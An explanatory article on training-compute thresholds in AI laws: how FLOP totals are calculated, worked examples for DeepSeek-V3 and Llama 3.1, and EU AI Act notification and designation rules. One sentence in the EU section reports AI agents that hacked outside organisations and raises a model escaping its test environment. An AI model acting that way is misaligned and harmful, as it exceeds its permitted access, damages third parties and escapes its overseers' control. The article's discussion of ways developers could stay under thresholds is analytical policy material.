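# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and the capable models they exempt

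## What a training-compute threshold is and why laws use one

A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation a developer can use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model before a law imposes duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a government office. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations in the AI Act of 2024. California set one ten times higher, at 10^26, in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025, and New York, Illinois and South Korea use the same figure. The earliest such rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025.

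Lawmakers chose training computation because developers can calculate it early and at little expense, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But some highly capable models need far less computation than the thresholds suggest, and their developers have no obligations, or far fewer, under these laws.

### Models, parameters and training data

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe training as a repeated process that exposes the model to data and adjusts its parameters. For a language model, the data are mostly text. The model predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This long first stage,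 called pre-training, repeats the process across trillions of words. Shorter rounds of fine-tuning on narrower material usually follow and turn the raw model into something like a chatbot. The computation used to answer people's requests to the finished model is called inference compute, and the thresholds do not count it.

The laws are aimed at general-purpose models. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. US state laws use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. The Californian statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires broad training data, a design for general output, and adaptability to many tasks. A system that only reads X-rays would fall outside both definitions, however much compute was used to train it.

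### What FLOP counts

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Descriptions of chips often use the same letters for speed, in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating would then be the car's speed. The legal thresholds apply only to the total.

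Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training. It is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in one week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and reaching 10^26 would take 530,000. Real training runs achieve only part of the rated speed, so they need more chips or more weeks. A developer can also estimate the total number of operations before training from the number of parameters and the amount of data.

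A model's total training compute depends on both its parameters and its data, so it is a poor guide to the model's size. A small model has few parameters and therefore takes little compute to run, but its training total can still be high if its developer trained it on an enormous amount of text. An efficient model, which can be any size, reaches a given level of capability with less training compute than earlier models needed.

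Distillation is one way to give a small model much of a larger model's skill with a fraction of the computation. A developer collects outputs from the large "teacher" model, such as its answers to many questions, and trains the smaller "student" model on them. Whether any of the teacher's computation counts toward the student's total is a legal question, and the answer can determine whether the student falls above or below the threshold.

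### What a trigger does

A trigger is the fact that brings a model or its developer under a law. It can be the amount of compute used to train the model, the developer's revenue or research spending (a company-size test), or what the trained model can do (a capability-based trigger). A model that meets the trigger is a covered model, and any other is exempt.

The compute thresholds determine who must test, report or publish, and none of them bans anything. Under Biden's order, a developer above the line had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and hand over the results of its "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate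 the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In California, a developer above 10^26 must publish a short report with each new model. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

The law has to apply before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. The AI Act's preamble acknowledges that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market (*Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on putting SB 53 into practice, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks fixing bad rules in place and waiting leaves the public exposed. According to the report, SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making developers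 produce the evidence. But a law cannot easily rely on test results to decide who has to run the tests, so its trigger needs to be some fact that is available sooner.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case that training compute is that fact. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the computation used to train a model and its "loss", a measure of how wrong its predictions are. More compute brings lower loss, which tends to come with greater capability. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails while many people depend on it.

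Only the first link in that chain is smooth. According to the Institute for Law & AI article, early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Someone who knew the compute figure could have roughly guessed the model's overall performance, but not the jump in arithmetic. Heim and Koessler grant that every link is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

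Compute is an imprecise measure, but it partly makes up for this by being known early. Because chips are so expensive, companies plan large training runs carefully and know the approximate total compute before they begin. A law can therefore impose duties during training, such as guarding the half-finished model against theft. Capability tests come too late for that. They also take a lot of work, and a developer can choose the ones that give favorable results.

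Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. If the training method stays the same, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a worse and therefore less risky model. Better methods deliver the same capability with less compute, but they regard this as natural progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters little to a regulator, since the model is exempt either way.

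Another advantage is that outsiders can, in principle, check the number. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the regimes it reviewed, including those of the EU and the US, relied on figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to verify those figures, or to tell whether a developer had avoided the threshold by distillation or by splitting up its training.

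A final reason to use a compute threshold is that a high one spares developers with little money. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. These figures assume a chip rental price that they admit is optimistic, and they exclude staff and earlier experiments. Start-ups and university groups seldom spend that much on one model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can train frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and that they do so once or twice a year.

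This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note from July 2026, counts only a handful of models above 10^26 so far but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

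California's legislature seems to have found this reasoning persuasive. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether others can verify the answer. Training compute meets the first two criteria well, and could meet the third if regulators built the means to check it.

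### A filter, with closer scrutiny behind it

Heim and Koessler argue, however, that compute should serve as a low-cost first filter that sets aside the great majority of models and picks out the few that deserve a closer look. It should not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt, apart from a few precautions that the developer can drop if they prove unnecessary. They argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties based on it should be. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should then determine what else is needed.

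Other fields of law also use numerical thresholds to trigger scrutiny without treating them as proof of harm. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

Under the AI Act, a provider that used more than 10^25 operations to train a model can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains that the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. SB 53 is more rigid. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no official can add models to that category or remove them from it.

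Many support using compute as a filter, though some do so with reservations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, advises against using training compute alone and concludes that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial screen. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls thresholds a useful pre-screen but says they cannot amount to a system of governance, because capability increasingly comes from how people run a model after training. The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further and disputes that compute reliably tracks risk.

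### Two ways a filter fails

Heim and Koessler call a threshold underinclusive if it exempts too many dangerous models, and overinclusive if it covers too many harmless ones, whose developers must then do pointless work. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both at once, a law needs a measure that tracks danger better, or a second measure alongside compute.

The level of a threshold affects which models a law covers. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so no known model exceeded the threshold in Biden's order. Europe's threshold, ten times lower, already covered Inflection-2 and, by outside estimates, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

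Wrongly including a harmless model is also easier to notice than missing a dangerous one. A developer whose harmless model is above the threshold has reason to complain and can use its own test results as support. The developer of a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't have to notify the regulator or report test results, so the regulator may first hear of the model when something goes wrong. This is a reason to worry more about missed dangerous models than a count of misclassified models would suggest. The burden on developers of harmless models still matters, and it grows as the duties get stricter.

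In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But they acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

A fixed threshold tends to become less accurate over time. The Institute for Law & AI article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a growing number of capable models would fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more of the ordinary models exceed it.

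### The main instruments in December 2026

Europe's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) dates their enforcement from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

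In the United States, the states have taken over from the revoked federal order. New York's final text moved closer to California's, including on some key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws together as a de facto national standard. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. South Korea uses compute alongside other criteria, including state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

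| Instrument | Line (more than) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety-framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
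| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million training cost | Vetoed; never in force |

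## Calculating a model's training compute

There are two standard ways to calculate a model's training compute. One counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires, and the other counts the computation its chips performed. When the figures for both are available, comparing the results is a useful check, because a large difference usually means that there was a mistake or that one count left out some training.

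### Counting from parameters and data

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For these models the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, explains where the number comes from. In the forward pass, the model processes the text and makes its prediction, which takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of these calculations takes about as many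 operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4. Adjusting the parameters adds little compute, because the program usually does it once for a large batch of tokens.

"Active" matters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Much of the model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the count is:

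6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) defines the parameter term as the model's total number of parameters, but it offers that formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

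The token figure is the number of tokens processed in training, so text that the model processes twice counts twice. One of the Commission's examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Software that measures operations can undercount them, because some tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers and the formula count them as two.

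### Counting from chips and time

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

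DeepSeek reported that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, reports that each chip achieved 385 trillion operations per second, 39% of its peak. Multiplying the chip-seconds by this speed gives 3.7 × 10^24 operations, 12% more than the estimate based on the parameter count.

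The difference comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The computation it requires depends on the length of the text as well as on the parameters. The 6-times rule leaves attention out and gives 222 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3. Zhao and colleagues put the actual figure at about 250 billion for passages of 4,096 tokens, which comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations over 14.8 trillion tokens. Some software also counts attention from each token to later ones, which the model never uses. Counting this way raises the calculated speed to 432 trillion operations per second and the total to 4.1 × 10^24.

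The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip method often relies on the first method's operation count. Developers generally calculate utilisation by dividing an operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, bases its utilisation on the 6-times rule and leaves out attention, which accounted for about 2% of the operations in that model's pre-training. Multiplying Beam's chip time by the chips' peak speed and average utilisation would therefore return the 6-times figure. The chip method is a real check when the utilisation comes from another source, or when the chip-hours include work that the token count missed.

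When no utilisation figure has been published, an analyst has to assume one, usually 30–50%. That range would put DeepSeek-V3 between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is accurate enough here. The same range would overstate Beam's pre-training compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8, because Beam's utilisation was 21% when running steadily and averaged 18% with restarts included.

Using the wrong peak speed can cause a worse error. The H100, the chip on which Nvidia based the H800, has several peak speeds, depending on how many bits it uses to store each number. Nvidia lists 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, warns about a third figure on the chip's datasheet, 3,958 trillion. It assumes a shortcut called sparsity that training generally doesn't use, which the datasheet doesn't make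 clear. DeepSeek trained largely in FP8 but calculated its 39% utilization against the BF16 peak. Applying that 39% to the FP8 peak doubles the total to 7.4 × 10^24. Applying it to the datasheet's figure gives 1.5 × 10^25, which makes an exempt model appear to exceed the EU's threshold.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters count. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

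6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model. The paper also reports speeds of 380 to 430 trillion operations per second on each H100, depending on the stage of training. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later updates, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the model. At 400 trillion operations per second, those hours come to 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 17% above the budget.

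Attention can't explain the gap this time, because Zhao and colleagues' figure for Llama, 2,448 billion operations per token, is less than 1% above what the 6-times rule gives. A likelier explanation is that the chip-hours include interruptions, restarts and work outside the main run, when the chips were not sustaining the reported speed. Both totals are about four times the EU's threshold and less than half the American one, so the gap doesn't change the legal result.

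### Why small models stay far below the thresholds

Rearranging the first formula gives the amount of text a model must process to reach a threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters uses 48 billion operations per token, so it would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations and about 2,080 trillion to reach 10^26.

| Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
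|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,667 trillion | 16,667 trillion |
| 8 billion | 208 trillion | 2,083 trillion |
| 37 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Actual small models fall well below these amounts. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the 6-times rule to a range of them. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on an unusually large 36 trillion tokens and still reaches only 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU's threshold and a sixtieth of California's. With that much data, a model would need about 46 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 and 460 billion to reach 10^26.

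A rough count is nearly always enough for a small model. Even a threefold error in the total would leave Qwen3-8B exempt from the compute-based duties. The details of counting matter for models within a few multiples of a threshold.

### Choices that change the total

Both calculations above mainly cover pre-training. Whether later stages matter depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3's developers used another 119,000 chip-hours to teach it to handle longer texts and only 5,000 for fine-tuning and other post-training. Together these added less than 5% to the chip time.

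Reinforcement learning can add much more compute. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating an answer takes only forward passes, so it takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. Training on the answer takes the usual 6, which brings the total to about 8 for an answer the developer uses, compared with 2 for one it discards. A count based only on the tokens used for training would omit all the compute used to generate answers.

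Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That would raise the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the article, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU was drafting the AI Act. By 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast for long, but counting only pre-training could now put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it. Reinforcement learning also often relies on a separate reward model to score answers, and many counts leave out the compute used to train it.

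When a developer fine-tunes someone else's model, the total depends on whether the original training compute is counted. Fine-tuning may use a tiny fraction of that compute, but the finished model benefits from both. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in its total and records the fine-tuning compute separately. The laws have their own rules for developers who modify an existing model, and they also differ on whether to count the compute used for a teacher model and the data it generated.

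Failed runs can matter more than any of the formula's approximations. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, adds 50% to his estimates of training cost for bugs, hardware problems and other mishaps. Adding 50% to a run of 7 × 10^24 operations would put it just past the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart DeepSeek-V3's training from an earlier saved version, but its published chip-hours leave out earlier research and trial runs. The European Commission lets developers exclude experiments that only provide knowledge to their staff.

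Developers also combine models by averaging their parameters. The averaging takes almost no compute, but the Commission also counts the compute used to train the original models. If a developer trains two models separately with 6 × 10^24 operations each and then merges them, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If both began as copies of one pre-trained model, the total includes that pre-training only once.

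The number format used in training affects how much chip time it takes to reach a threshold. Operations on 8-bit numbers are less precise than those on 16-bit numbers, but an H100 can do about twice as many per second. Epoch AI and the Commission both count them equally. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore cut the chip time needed to reach 10^25 operations by up to half, though the model's total operation count stays the same.

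Chips sometimes repeat part of the forward pass because storing its results would take too much memory. Repeating all of it raises training compute by a third, from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. The Commission and most published utilisation figures exclude this recomputation, but raw measurements from the chips may include it.

### Proposed accounting rules

Two developers could make these choices differently and report different totals for the same training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for a common standard. The paper is not about any particular law.

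| Principle | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Count all the money and compute a project spends | Developers can move work into steps that a narrow count ignores |
| Leave out free, openly available resources from others | Nobody can trace the compute behind every downloaded model or dataset |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Counting it would discourage safety work |
| Accept reasonable estimates | Exact figures may be unobtainable, for instance when a developer uses another company's closed model |
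| Require itemised reports that auditors can check | Regulators need to see the reasons for estimates and exemptions |
| Set independent thresholds for cost and compute | Developers can reduce one by increasing the other |
| Update thresholds and counting rules regularly | Training methods change quickly |

The first principle is the most contentious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, had recommended counting only end-to-end training and excluding recomputation and abandoned branches. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers hide much of their work. They want abandoned branches counted because developers get good models partly by training several versions and keeping the best one.

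A broad count makes the total harder to predict, because research often serves several models at once and a developer can't know in advance how many runs will fail. That weakens one of the main reasons for using compute, which was that the figure could be known early. Casper and colleagues accept that there will be grey areas and rely on the itemised reports to expose them. Such reports would also be useful under a narrow rule, since a regulator could see how much a developer had left out.

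The exemptions also need limits, because a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and claim it was a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. For the safety exemption, they would require a developer to show that the work did not also make the model more capable. Training a model to refuse criminal requests could qualify, but general fine-tuning would not.

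The proposal sets thresholds for both compute and cost because a developer could stay under a single threshold by changing its source of training data. Paying people to write examples costs a lot of money but uses no compute, while generating them by machine is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Under the proposal, a model would be covered if it crossed either threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 required a newly trained model to cross both, so developers could easily have avoided coverage by switching data sources.

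### Estimates from outside

When a developer publishes little, outsiders must guess at the chips, the training time or the amount of data, and the error can be far larger than any of the effects above. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a range intended to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Grade | Range around the estimate | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | Published figures, or one modest assumption such as utilisation |
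| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Further gaps, such as an unknown number format |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Plausible ranges for unpublished training time and hardware |

Epoch AI grades its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. A speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 would mean a range from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, so the model could be well below the EU's threshold or well above California's. Even a "likely" estimate would have to be below 10^24 or above 10^26 to show whether a model had crossed 10^25.

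Shortly before the EU's rules took effect in August 2025, the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, the much lower figure that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Another 126 models, more than a third of the candidates, might also have been above it, but outsiders could not tell with confidence.

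When almost nothing about a model is public, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve for each test relating compute to scores, using models whose compute is known, and then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's scores. This works best when the models turn compute into capability about equally well, so Epoch AI suggests comparing only models of similar efficiency. A distilled or unusually efficient model scores higher than its compute would predict, so the curve overestimates its compute. The method is therefore least reliable for capable models that fall below a threshold, because their high scores can make them look as if they are above it.

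## Testing a model against the EU AI Act

The AI Act leaves it to the company that trained a model to calculate the training compute, which the company can do from its own records. Above 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission expects a model to be general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes systemic risk, and heavier duties apply as well.

The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whose annex contains the counting rules discussed above, and does not appear in the Act itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said that it will follow the guidelines in doing so. A provider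 (the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name) would therefore need a good reason to depart from them.

### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do, but the Commission decided that it could not list them all, so it uses training compute and type of output instead. A model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, and the Commission based the threshold on an estimate of how much compute such a model usually takes to train. Its draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the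 figure after dropping from its sample the models that academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research.

In the sample, whether a model crosses this threshold depends only loosely on its size. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it, because training on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP after processing 36 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 2.1 trillion tokens, and Qwen3-8B's training compute is 17 times the threshold.

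The European Commission allows exceptions above and below the 10^23 FLOP threshold. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess, forecasts the weather or sharpens images is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because its task is too narrow. A model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. An unusually efficient small model could qualify this way, so its provider should also check what the model can do. For this first test, the provider counts only the computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, so generating training data does not count yet.

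The duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the provider offers it for download, through an interface or inside a phone app, whether paid or free. It also counts a model used only inside the company if that use is essential to a service the company offers others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

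The definition excludes models that a developer is still using for research or prototyping before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case may test whether the exclusion still applies when a model escapes from a test environment. The guidelines suggest that the Act would cover such a model if it is a systemic-risk model, because providers must keep assessing the risks of those models throughout their "lifecycle", which the Commission considers to begin when the main pre-training run starts.

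### Does it pose systemic risk?

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission interprets the capability standard as rising when the best models improve, while the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission changes it.

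The presumption can be wrong about a model on either side of the threshold. An older model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may have fallen far behind the leading models, but the presumption still applies to it. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that equals the leading models meets the legal test as written, yet on the Commission's reading its provider does not have to report it. For now, the Commission recognises only two reasons for a provider to notify it. Either the model crosses 10^25 FLOP, or the provider has heavily modified a model that already poses systemic risk. The Commission could add benchmark scores as another trigger through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until it does, it has to find the capable models below the threshold itself.

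### What counts towards 10^25

The count for this test is broader than the one for 10^23. The provider adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produced).

A provider must count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that the public cannot access, even if it discards some of that data. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public material.

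The annex to the guidelines lets a provider leave the compute used to train a teacher model out of its student's total, along with the compute used to train reward models and run safety tests. The student's total still includes the compute used to generate the teacher's unpublished answers, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. However, *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a note on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, counts the original model's compute towards distilled versions of it. That is hard to reconcile with the annex, at least for a student that a developer trains from scratch.

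The answer may change if the developer builds the student from the teacher's own parameters, for example by removing some of the teacher's layers and retraining the rest. When a developer starts from existing parameters, the Commission includes the compute that went into them. The student's total would therefore seem to include the teacher's training compute, even though the developer also used distillation.

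### Notifying the Commission

A provider has to estimate a model's total training compute before starting the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission, so the notification may arrive months before the model is finished. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking compute during training and after release, because later rounds of reinforcement learning could take the model over the threshold.

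The notification gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which reproduces the Act's procedural rules, shows that the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if it learns that the provider failed to report it. The systemic-risk duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission can also fine the provider for not notifying it.

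### Contesting the presumption

A provider that wants to contest the presumption makes its case in the notification. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider has the burden of proof and should submit its test results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission also advises it to describe the model's design, data and training methods. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so a provider whose model is just over the threshold has a better chance than one whose model is at ten times the threshold.

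If a provider argues that its capable model should be exempt because it has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the Commission will reject the argument, because the provider must still manage the risk. The provider can use those safeguards to meet its duty to reduce the risk.

The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. Companies with large but ordinary models should find it easier to get this relief as the gap between their models and the best ones grows.

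### Designating a model below the threshold

To designate a model that never reached 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, the Commission must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces Annex XIII of the Act, which contains the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

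- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
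- its reach in the EU's internal market, where the Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

A small distilled model would usually be unremarkable on the first three criteria, which overlap heavily. The case for designating it would have to rest on its test results, the tools it can use or the number of people who use it.

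The European Commission can act on a model because of its reach, regardless of how it was trained. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding, meaning software around a model that lets it plan or use tools. The presumption at 10,000 business users concerns only the reach criterion, so a popular model does not automatically become a systemic-risk model. The Act leaves it to the Commission to weigh the criteria against one another.

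A designated provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission confirms its decision, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission has had the power to designate models below the threshold since 2 August 2025, but no such designation seems to have become public by early December 2026. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, and no list seems to have appeared. Without the list, a company that builds on someone else's model has to ask the provider which set of duties applies.

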